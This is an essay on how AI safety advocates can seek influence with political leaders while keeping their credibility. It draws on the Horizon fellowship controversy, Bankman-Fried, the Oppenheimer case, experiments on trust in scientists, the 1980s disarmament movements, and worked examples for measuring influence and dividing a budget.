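Politico's article was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. A year later, Horizon fellows were working for the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation, for a fourth senator who wanted to license AI developers, and in the defence, homeland security and state departments. Fellows work inside these offices, so they aren't doing targeted persuasion themselves. But they help control who gets a hearing there, so advocates benefit when fellows are sympathetic.

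David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where Horizon's fellows came from. He invited readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a group that looked independent. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not send fellows to particular offices. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a fellowship too. Horizon also published its fellows' biographies, which Politico used. But Zwetsloot didn't answer the most important question, which was how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

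In April 2023 Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing AI to several people at another group of foundations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the document was not final, which is a common reason for keeping a draft private. Briefing both parties was also good practice, but the request still looked bad in print. The conservative Washington Examiner later ran its own version of the Horizon story, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, so the complaint has now come from both sides of American politics.

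Ngo offers an explanation for such reactions in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), which he wrote while at OpenAI. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants. Outsiders can't check its motives, so they judge it by its effect on who holds power, and they resist. Ngo counts criticism of billionaire philanthropy, hostile journalism and the movement for open-source AI as examples of this resistance.

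Ngo's readers raised several objections. They said that OpenAI was seeking far more power than its critics, and that Ngo had not at first mentioned that he worked there. They also said he had no data for his claim that AI safety advocates seek power more than most movements do, and suggested environmentalists and the Fabian Society as possible counterexamples. Others argued that asking a government to restrain AI companies gives the person who asks very little power, and that any movement that wants to impose costs on an industry will meet resistance, however modestly it behaves. Ngo replied that seeking power can be right and still provoke resistance, because outsiders react to the accumulation of power and not to the reason for it.

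The objection about asking governments holds for some requests. An advocate who asks a president for a public law that courts can review gains little personally, but one who asks for a body with the movement's own members on its board gains a good deal and should expect the reaction Ngo describes. Ngo recommends work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much power. He also suggests caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since events will do much to persuade them.

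### One patron or one party

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and effective altruism's most famous donor, paid for a large political operation to promote pandemic prevention, a cause that many people who worry about AI also support. According to press coverage quoted by the Independent Institute, the operation included at least 26 lobbyists and more than $1 million in lobbying in a year, plus about $28 million that a political committee spent on Democratic candidates in the 2022 elections. More than a third of the committee's money supported one first-time candidate in Oregon, who lost his primary after annoying local Democrats.

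FTX collapsed that November. Prosecutors found that Bankman-Fried's circle had made more than 300 illegal contributions, hiding the source or using company funds. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said the contributions were meant partly to improve his standing in Washington and to win over candidates who could help pass laws he wanted (*Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*, 2024). Many politicians, mostly Democrats, had to return the money (Fortune, 2023). A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, but prosecutors then dropped the separate campaign finance case, so no court tried him on it (Fortune, 2024). Some charities he had funded distanced themselves from him, and Devex reported that Stanford took down its announcement of a $1.5 million grant for pandemic research.

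Effective altruists can fairly say that Bankman-Fried deceived them too, and that Open Philanthropy's money was never his, but the association lasted. In 2023, Politico introduced effective altruism to its readers as the movement that the disgraced Bankman-Fried had made famous. Three years later, the movement's name was still useful to the people circulating memos against Amodei in the White House. People outside FTX could not easily have foreseen the fraud, but it was plain that a new cause in Washington depended on one man's fortune.

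Bankman-Fried's contacts in both parties did not protect him, because he hid them. The indictment quotes a consultant telling a colleague to be "the center left face of our spending", while Salame gave mostly to Republicans.

Opponents can also tie a cause to one party. In September 2026, Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic over AI. Basu reports that some people inside AI companies fear the public will come to see warnings about catastrophe as anti-Trump politics. Sacks has endorsed a campaign fund of more than $100 million that aims to punish candidates who favour tougher regulation, which gives Republicans in particular a reason to avoid the cause. A later review of Ngo's essay argues that American politics would have polarised the issue anyway once it became prominent, and that advocates had little power to prevent this.

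Voters had not divided along party lines over AI by October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which people in both parties were worried and few trusted either party to manage AI. An advocate who appears only with Democrats, or only with the president's friends, would give up an advantage the cause still has with voters in both parties.

### What experiments show about advocacy and trust

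Researchers have tested whether speaking out costs scientists the public's trust. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 American adults a short biography and one Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. The post varied at random. In some versions Wilson only described new evidence, in others he called for action on climate change, and in others he backed a particular policy. The results appeared in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

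One of Kotcher's co-authors explains in The Conversation that people trusted Wilson about equally in almost every version, even when he wanted to cut emissions from coal power stations. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Conservatives trusted him less than others did, whether or not he advocated anything. Participants rated all of his posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment did not test partisan statements. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warns against reading the result as permission to say anything.

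Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect of a partisan statement. In the summer of 2021 he surveyed 4,260 American adults. A random half read a summary of the editorial in which the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden the year before, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

Among Trump's supporters, the endorsement reduced trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was impartial by 0.63. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and social scientists usually call 0.8 a large effect.) Zhang then offered everyone free articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump's supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, and the endorsement cut this by 14.2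 percentage points. It also slightly reduced their trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations on the same two questions.

Biden's supporters trusted *Nature*'s knowledge only 0.11 standard deviations more, and there was little sign that the message changed anyone's opinion of either candidate. In an audience split evenly between the two camps, trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations on average ((0.85 − 0.11) ÷ 2).

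Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who already assumed it had happened. Zhang takes this as evidence that people were learning something about *Nature*, not merely reacting to the mention of Trump. It also suggests that people lose more trust when an allegiance surprises them.

Zhang measured each person only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted, and his sample had too many Biden supporters. Other researchers found similar results with different designs. When a team showed 3,700 Americans made-up profiles of academics, people rated the politically neutral ones most credible, and the others lost more credibility the stronger their political posts were, on either side. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) reports an experiment from October 2020 in which an endorsement by Trump lowered Americans' intention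 to take a Covid vaccine by 9 points and split their responses by party. An endorsement by the government scientist Anthony Fauci raised it by 5.5 points, with no party split.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that advocates lose little credibility by backing a specific policy, unless the policy is itself divisive, and lose a lot by backing a candidate. None of them tested what happens when the public learns about a private meeting. The experiments also measured the trust of ordinary people, whereas a leader may well prefer an adviser who has taken the leader's side, so an advocate could gain standing with a president by taking a side that loses the trust of half the country.

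### One version in private, another in public

Advocates who brief ministers often recommend first helping with whatever the minister is working on, and raising the risk of extinction later, once the minister trusts them. Some delay is sensible, since a minister can absorb only so much in one meeting. But advocates may keep postponing the subject, and end up talking to the minister only about transparency rules while telling donors that everyone may die. ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians suggests that this caution is often unnecessary.

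Private statements can also become public. Sam Altman's 2015 emails to Elon Musk, proposing to build the technology he had just publicly warned about, came out in a lawsuit. Horizon told Politico that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Reporters then found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the two statements may be compatible, but Horizon had to explain the difference afterwards.

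J. Robert Oppenheimer lost much more when his private advice came out. After losing the argument over the hydrogen bomb, he stayed on as a government adviser with access to secrets. Lewis Strauss, who had been on the winning side, became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1953. That November a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access while they investigated.

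Kenneth Nichols, one of the officers who had passed Szilard's petition up the chain of command in 1945, sent the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, but Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and discouraging other scientists from working on it. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June the commission upheld the result four to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway.

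Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and the Atomic Energy Commission said it denied him clearance because of his character and associations, not his opinions. But it had cleared him in 1947, when it already knew most of the same facts. Since then he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, Lewis Strauss had become the commission's chairman, and fear of communists had grown. It seems unlikely that anyone would have reopened his case if he had supported the bomb.

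The commission then published the transcript, nearly a thousand pages long, although witnesses had expected their testimony to stay confidential. Edward Teller had testified that he would feel safer with the country's interests in other hands, and many physicists shunned him afterwards. The government cancelled the decision against Oppenheimer in 2022, 55 years after he died.

Oppenheimer could lose his influence suddenly because it depended on a clearance that his opponents could take away. Matthew Meselson was a professor at Harvard, so the most Kissinger could have done was stop answering his letters. Someone who argues for caution from a job inside a government or an AI company is in Oppenheimer's position, and should assume that opponents will one day read everything on record about them.

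### Profiling, flattery and manipulation

Preparing for a meeting by studying the other person is ordinary diplomacy. Jimmy Carter read CIA profiles of Anwar Sadat and Menachem Begin before negotiating peace between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. A president's speeches and past bargains are public, and an advocate who ignores them wastes the president's time. The Baruch Plan coalition's profiles go further by reading private unease into public statements. These guesses may be wrong, and most people dislike being the subject of them.

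Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), argues that manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of what the manipulators themselves think appropriate. On this view, it isn't manipulative to frighten a leader about AI if the advocate thinks fear is the right response and presents the evidence fairly, but exaggerating a rival's progress to cause the same fear would be manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. That suggests asking whether the method would still work if the leader knew about it.

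Meselson's toxin paper passes both tests, because its point about the president's credibility was true and Meselson thought it a good reason for a ban. The appeal to Trump's pride in a historic deal is harder to judge. A treaty with China probably would be a historic achievement, and wanting credit for one is a respectable motive. Some advocates might also tell Trump that the original Baruch Plan was presented on his birthday. That is harmless as a joke to open a conversation, but it fails Noggle's test if used as an argument, because no advocate believes the date is a reason to sign a treaty.

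Praise can be sincere, as were the compliments Kissinger collected for Nixon after the decision on biological weapons. Praise after a decision also shows a leader which behaviour earns approval, but false praise beforehand teaches the leader nothing about the risk.

An advocate who wins over a leader with flattery is competing with richer people, who will usually win, and leaves the leader without an argument to use against the next flatterer. A leader who later discovers that the flattery was insincere will probably also distrust the evidence that came with it. Some advocates would answer that their opponents flatter the president without scruple, and that survival matters more than his vanity. A few insincere compliments do seem a minor wrong if AI could kill everyone, but Sacks and Huang could use the same reasoning, since they think losing to China would be a disaster. They also have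 better access and more to offer.

### Working rules

Advocates can protect their credibility by disclosing who pays them, and any links to AI companies or past government jobs, in the first email, before anyone asks. Skaggs's complaint about the Horizon fellows was about disclosure, and fellowships that pay salaries in Congress are otherwise routine. Zhang's finding about surprise also suggests disclosing early, although he studied a political allegiance, not a source of money. Disclosure won't satisfy critics who object to the money itself, and it may lose advocates access to some people.

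Advocates are more likely to keep their credibility if they make the same claims to every audience. The emphasis can change, since a treasury secretary needs to hear about banks and a general about weapons, but the estimate of the danger and the policy request should stay the same. One test is whether the advocate could publish the private memo next to the public essay without having to explain anything. The evidence for this rule is a handful of cases, including Altman's emails and Oppenheimer's transcript, and it omits cases in which the inconsistency never became public. Meetings can still be confidential. Meselson worked quietly with Kissinger, and his papers made the same case as his Senate testimony.

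Advocates can protect their credibility by stating their uncertainty, preferably as a number. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), a set of experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. Informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost zero to almost certain, so an advocate can give a personal estimate, say how far others differ, and explain what would change it. An advocate who predicts a date with certainty and is wrong will have a hard time getting a second meeting.

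Advocates can protect their credibility by keeping open contact with several parties and not endorsing candidates in the movement's name. Zhang's experiment is the best evidence for this, and the British institute is a real example, having survived a change of government with the support of both main parties. Individuals can still vote and donate as they like, though someone will take note of a well-known advocate's donations. This approach has a drawback when one party holds all the power, because the president's staff may see a meeting with the opposition as disloyal. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving both parties the same briefing in the same week and telling each that it has done so.

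## Dividing effort with public advocacy and measuring results

An organisation that can afford both private meetings and a public campaign has to decide how much to spend on each. If either would have the same effect, it should fund whichever is cheaper. If a president acts on a private warning only when voters are worried too, the organisation should fund both. The best-documented case of the two approaches being used together is the 1980s, when millions of people marched against nuclear weapons while a few scientists privately advised the leader of the Soviet Union.

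### Reagan, Gorbachev and the movements of the 1980s

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Up to a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but later that month it voted money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Western Europe against new American missiles, but the missiles arrived on schedule in November 1983.

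The movement did not get what it asked for, but it had larger indirect effects. In 1981 Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. He made the offer partly to answer European protesters, and some of his officials backed it because they expected Moscow to refuse. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that went further, banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

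Reagan's diary is a rare record of a president reacting to a piece of public advocacy. On October 10, 1983 he watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He couldn't tell whether it would help the "anti nukes", but wrote that his own reaction was that the country needed a deterrent and had to make sure there was never a nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched the film when it aired six weeks later.

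Reagan did not come to support the freeze, but in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer attributes the change to shocks the previous autumn, including the film, a Pentagon briefing on plans for nuclear war, and signs that Soviet officials had feared a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. The shocks affected a man who had disliked nuclear weapons since the 1940s. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters much more credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). Reagan himself said that rearmament had made America strong enough to negotiate. He was also running for re-election in 1984 against an opponent who supported the freeze.

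On the Soviet side the persuasion was more private. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, advised Mikhail Gorbachev and kept in touch with Western scientists such as Frank von Hippel of Princeton. Matthew Evangelista traces these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and did not resume them until February 1987, although the United States kept testing. Under a 1986 agreement between Velikhov's academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan that July. Soviet governments had resisted inspectors on their territory for decades, so admitting the seismologists was a significant concession, and it is hard to explain without the scientists who proposed it.

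Their part in the 1987 treaty is less clear. Gorbachev had refused to sign anything on missiles in Europe unless Reagan also limited his planned missile defences. Velikhov and others told him that the Soviet Union could overcome such defences cheaply, so he had no need to hold out. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, said publicly in Moscow that the two questions should be separated, and two weeks later Gorbachev did so. But in the days before this decision, Alexander Yakovlev, a senior party official, had sent Gorbachev a memorandum urging the same thing, and the weak economy gave Gorbachev his own reason to want a deal.

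Evangelista thinks the structure of the state affects how scientists influence policy. Soviet scientists had very few ways to reach the leadership, but a general secretary they persuaded could change policy quickly. American scientists could easily find a sympathetic senator, but a senator could do much less. This is relevant to comparing Washington with Beijing. However, Velikhov also had access under Gorbachev's predecessors and got much less from them.

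The leaders' own convictions decided whether anything happened, and the scientists had the most influence on which steps Gorbachev took. The public movements made agreement politically attractive and helped to produce the American offer that became the treaty. Public pressure in the West also strengthened the scientists' private case to Gorbachev, because a one-sided halt to testing would have gained the Soviet Union little if millions of Westerners had not cared about nuclear weapons.

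### Radical groups and moderate ones

Public movements include people whose methods may embarrass private advocates. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares the protest group Stop AI with the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and contrasts it with the insider approach that AI safety advocates have traditionally taken. Such groups could make private advocates look reasonable by comparison, or they could discredit all AI safety advocates.

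Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The experiments varied whether the first group made radical demands and whether it used radical tactics, such as throwing stones at the cars of fossil fuel employees.

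When a second group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and, on a different scale, from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate change experiment. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Willingness to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its event also rose, from 48.88 to 53.13. The radical group lost support. Participants seem to have judged the moderates by contrast with the radicals, since they rated the moderates' tactics as less radical after reading about more radical ones.

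Radical demands alone had no detectable effect on support for the moderates. Some AI safety advocates argue that calling for a complete halt makes smaller requests look sensible, but these experiments do not support that argument.

Later results are mixed. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports no benefit for a moderate group in an experiment on 8,001 French citizens. Reading about extreme protests also made people less willing to support climate policies such as a carbon tax, an effect Simpson and colleagues had looked for but not found. In *They're going too far*, an experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults, radicals helped moderates only when the moderates openly distanced themselves from them. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, found both positive and negative effects and linked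 violence to the negative ones.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes them more likely to contrast the groups, and that a movement's opponents may persuade the public that the two are the same. Trump's allies have done something similar by tying Amodei to effective altruism. An advocate who meets ministers should therefore condemn violence plainly and early. All of these experiments tested members of the general public, and a minister who meets advocates in person may judge them differently.

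### The disagreement among AI safety advocates

The essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues for spending far more on talking to people in power. It estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate (202.5 full-time posts against 55.75) and proposes one or even three advocates per researcher. Its author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and says readers should discount the argument accordingly.

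The essay also argues against targeting only a single leader. It claims that a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers' views, so advocates should aim at the 100 or so people who set policy and the 1,000 around them, and should expect to repeat themselves. In the deep canvassing research that the essay cites, a ten-minute doorstep conversation moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. One meeting with a minister's chief of staff, who has many other priorities, may have no more effect.

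The essay cites in support a survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. Asked which fields most needed more resources, respondents put advocacy, policy and governance at the top, while technical safety research came tenth of 14. The published results cover 59 people, who could each choose up to three fields. The organisers had invited leaders of a fairly small community, and one critic complained that they had partly selected for agreement. The survey also doesn't show how to divide money between private meetings and public campaigns, because "advocacy" covers both.

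The essay's other evidence is a count of meetings in Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry. Industry still outnumbered civil society at five Commission workshops held before the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed some of the duties in the EU's AI Act. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) reports that 114 of the 138 attendees were companies and nine were civil society groups.

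The number of meetings measures access, which is a poor measure of influence. During the 2023 lobbying, the European Parliament dropped a plan to treat chatbots like ChatGPT as high-risk by default and proposed lighter duties for the models behind them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the change to the companies. But the final act put binding duties on the makers of the largest models, even though industry had seven times as many meetings as civil society. Many of the civil society groups work on privacy and discrimination, so advocates worried about catastrophe may have had very few of the sector's 12 meetings.

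Measuring results by counting words is also difficult. The essay's author searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then used an AI model to check for the idea instead of the word, and found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar.

Defenders of quiet insider work reply that the public sees very little of what governments decide. In France, for example, the president and a few officials settle most national AI policy, so briefing one adviser well may achieve more than a parliamentary campaign. Insiders can ask for modest measures, such as incident reporting, that protesters ignore. They also think donors undervalue their work, since a private memo can't appear in an annual report. They admit that an election can end their access.

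Supporters of a broad movement point to politicians' incentives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that policymakers in democracies respond to public demand, at least in the constituencies that matter to them. Campaigners for a pause describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she could not act without public support. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But the bottleneck essay cites a Gallup question on which only about 1% named AI as the country's most important problem, and politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how people vote.

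Advocates may also find that the public would rather talk about harms other than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. A movement about jobs or data centres could grow much faster, but might demand laws that do little about loss of control. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement gained from having some groups change how the public thinks while others pushed for specific changes.

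Public advocacy and targeted persuasion can help each other. A poll showing public support lets an adviser tell a minister that a measure is politically safe, and a prepared adviser can turn sudden public alarm into a draft law. But a public campaign that ties the issue to one party can also make insiders lose access to officials.

### Judging the result with one leader and no comparison group

Researchers could brief half of a group of mayors and compare them with the rest, but they can't run that comparison on a president because there is only one at a time. They have to reconstruct the counterfactual effect of a private meeting afterward, as historians do with Meselson's influence on Nixon. Unlike historians, advocates can prepare for this work before anyone knows the outcome.

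1. Write down the request, the deadline and what would count as a yes. Then estimate the chance of a yes without the meeting and with it. Ask somebody with no stake in the project to make the same estimates.
2. List the other things that could produce the same decision, such as an accident, a rival's announcement or an election, and say in advance how much each would raise the chance.
3. Keep dated copies of everything sent. Afterwards, look for drafts, calendars and witnesses that can establish what the leader's staff had already decided before the meeting.
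4. Count what the leader gave up. A delay or a budget is evidence, and so is a public position that angers an ally. Praise for the memo is not.

A reader of the bottleneck essay proposed expanding its four levels of policymaker to eight, partly to separate private concern from public statements. Outsiders can check only the top four levels. Insiders often count how many of their recommendations appear in official documents. But officials mostly adopt wording they already found acceptable, so a high count may mean that the advocate learned to recommend what officials would have done anyway.

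In an invented example, an advocate asks the head of an AI company on March 1 to wait 30 days after training its next model before using it for AI research, with an exemption for urgent security fixes. The advocate will count any wait of at least 14 days by September as a partial yes. Before the meeting, the advocate estimates a 10% chance of that without the meeting and a 15% chance with it. On May 20 the company announces a 21-day wait that exempts security fixes.

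The company's decision to adopt a wait may not have been due to the meeting. If the meeting raised the chance of adoption from 10% to 15%, it made the difference in only 5 of every 15 cases in which the company adopts a wait, or 33%, assuming it could not have dissuaded the company. But a competitor had adopted a 14-day wait in April, and the advocate had written beforehand that this would raise the chances to 30% without the meeting and 35% with it. The chance that the meeting made the difference therefore falls to 5 in 35, or 14%.

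The exemption in the announcement closely follows the advocate's memo. Suppose this is only four times as likely if the meeting caused the decision as if it didn't, since a company that had already decided might still borrow a useful clause. The odds were 5 to 30 and become 20 to 30, a 40% chance. Then a former employee shares a draft dated February 10, three weeks before the meeting, that already contains the 21-day wait but no exemption. If such a draft is five times as likely if the meeting didn't cause the decision, the odds become 4 to 30, or about 12%. Some chance remains because companies abandon many drafts, and the meeting may have saved this one.

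In August the company finishes a model and holds it back for the full 21 days, even though a competitor gains ground. It has kept its promise, but that is no evidence about who caused the promise. The company granted most of the request, and the memo very probably supplied the exemption, but the meeting probably did not cause the wait. An advocate who wants a number can credit the meeting with 12% of the 21 days, or about two and a half days.

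The figures in the example are all guesses, and an advocate will be tempted to choose flattering ones. A colleague can guard against this by setting the multipliers without knowing which answer the advocate hopes for. Credit is also hard to divide. If a leader acted only because two groups independently gave the same warning, each warning was necessary and each group can truthfully claim full credit, so a donor who adds up their reports will count one decision twice.

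For small requests, an advocate can run a randomised experiment on one person. Zelizer did this with legislators by randomly choosing which bills each would hear about. Suppose an adviser to a minister has six minor proposals that seem equally likely to succeed. The adviser picks three at random, raises only those, and waits. If the minister adopts exactly those three, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a random choice of three from six would match only 1 time in 20. The method can't test a treaty, and it only works if the proposals don't affect one another. But an organisation could use it to learn whether its briefings have any effect, which few organisations know.

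### Dividing a budget

Private meetings mostly raise the probability of the early steps in the chain from access to lasting action, and public pressure mostly raises the probability of the later ones. Suppose an organisation has $1 million and succeeds only if a leader is convinced and is then willing to act. Private work raises the chance of convincing the leader, and public work raises the chance that a convinced leader is willing to act. The figures below are invented.

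In case A, the leader has barely heard the argument, and the request is easy to grant. The chance that the leader is convinced starts at 20%, and each $100,000 of private work adds 3 percentage points. The chance that a convinced leader acts starts at 50%, and each $100,000 of public work adds 2 percentage points.

In case B, the leader is already worried, but the request is expensive. The chance that the leader is convinced starts at 70%, and each $100,000 of private work adds only 1 percentage point. The chance that a convinced leader acts starts at 5%, and each $100,000 of public work adds 2 percentage points.

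| Private work | Public work | Chance of success in case A | Chance of success in case B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0 | 25% | 4% | 14.5% |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | 21% | 11.3% | 16.1% |
| $300,000 | $700,000 | 18.6% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| $0 | $1 million | 14% | 17.5% | 15.8% |

In case A it is best to spend everything on private work, and in case B everything on public work. In general, the next dollar is best spent where it raises a probability by the largest proportion. Raising a leader's willingness from 5% to 7% multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, while raising conviction from 70% to 71% hardly changes it.

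An organisation that thinks the two cases equally likely does best with about a third of its effort in private work, but its average chance of success barely changes with the exact split. Finding out which case is true matters more. An organisation that knew would succeed 25% of the time in case A and 17.5% in case B, an average of 21.3%, compared with 16.2% without that knowledge. A few early conversations with the leader's staff might settle the question. If they ask whether the danger is real, the organisation is probably in case A. If they agree about the danger and ask who else will slow down, or how slowing down will affect the next election, it is closer to case B.

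In case A, some of the budget should go to the public campaign if a convinced leader's willingness to act started below 33% instead of at 50%. Asking the leader for more could easily lower it that far. But when a decision is due in six months, a campaign that needs two years adds nothing, so even in case B the organisation can only pay for meetings, which may not be enough.

A public campaign may also irritate the leader. In case B, public work alone would still beat private work alone unless the campaign cut the chance that the leader is convinced from 70% to below 16%. In case A, a campaign that irritated the leader would be a waste.

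The heads of the frontier companies look like case B for anything larger than a short delay, since most of them already say that AI is dangerous. A minister in a country that has never discussed the subject looks like case A. Trump fits neither, because he calls the danger a hoax and would have to give up growth he takes credit for. When both probabilities start low, the organisation needs both kinds of work, and its chance of success is small however it divides the money. If the probabilities start at 10% and 5% and the gains are those of case A, an even split gives a 25% × 15% chance of success, or just under 4%.
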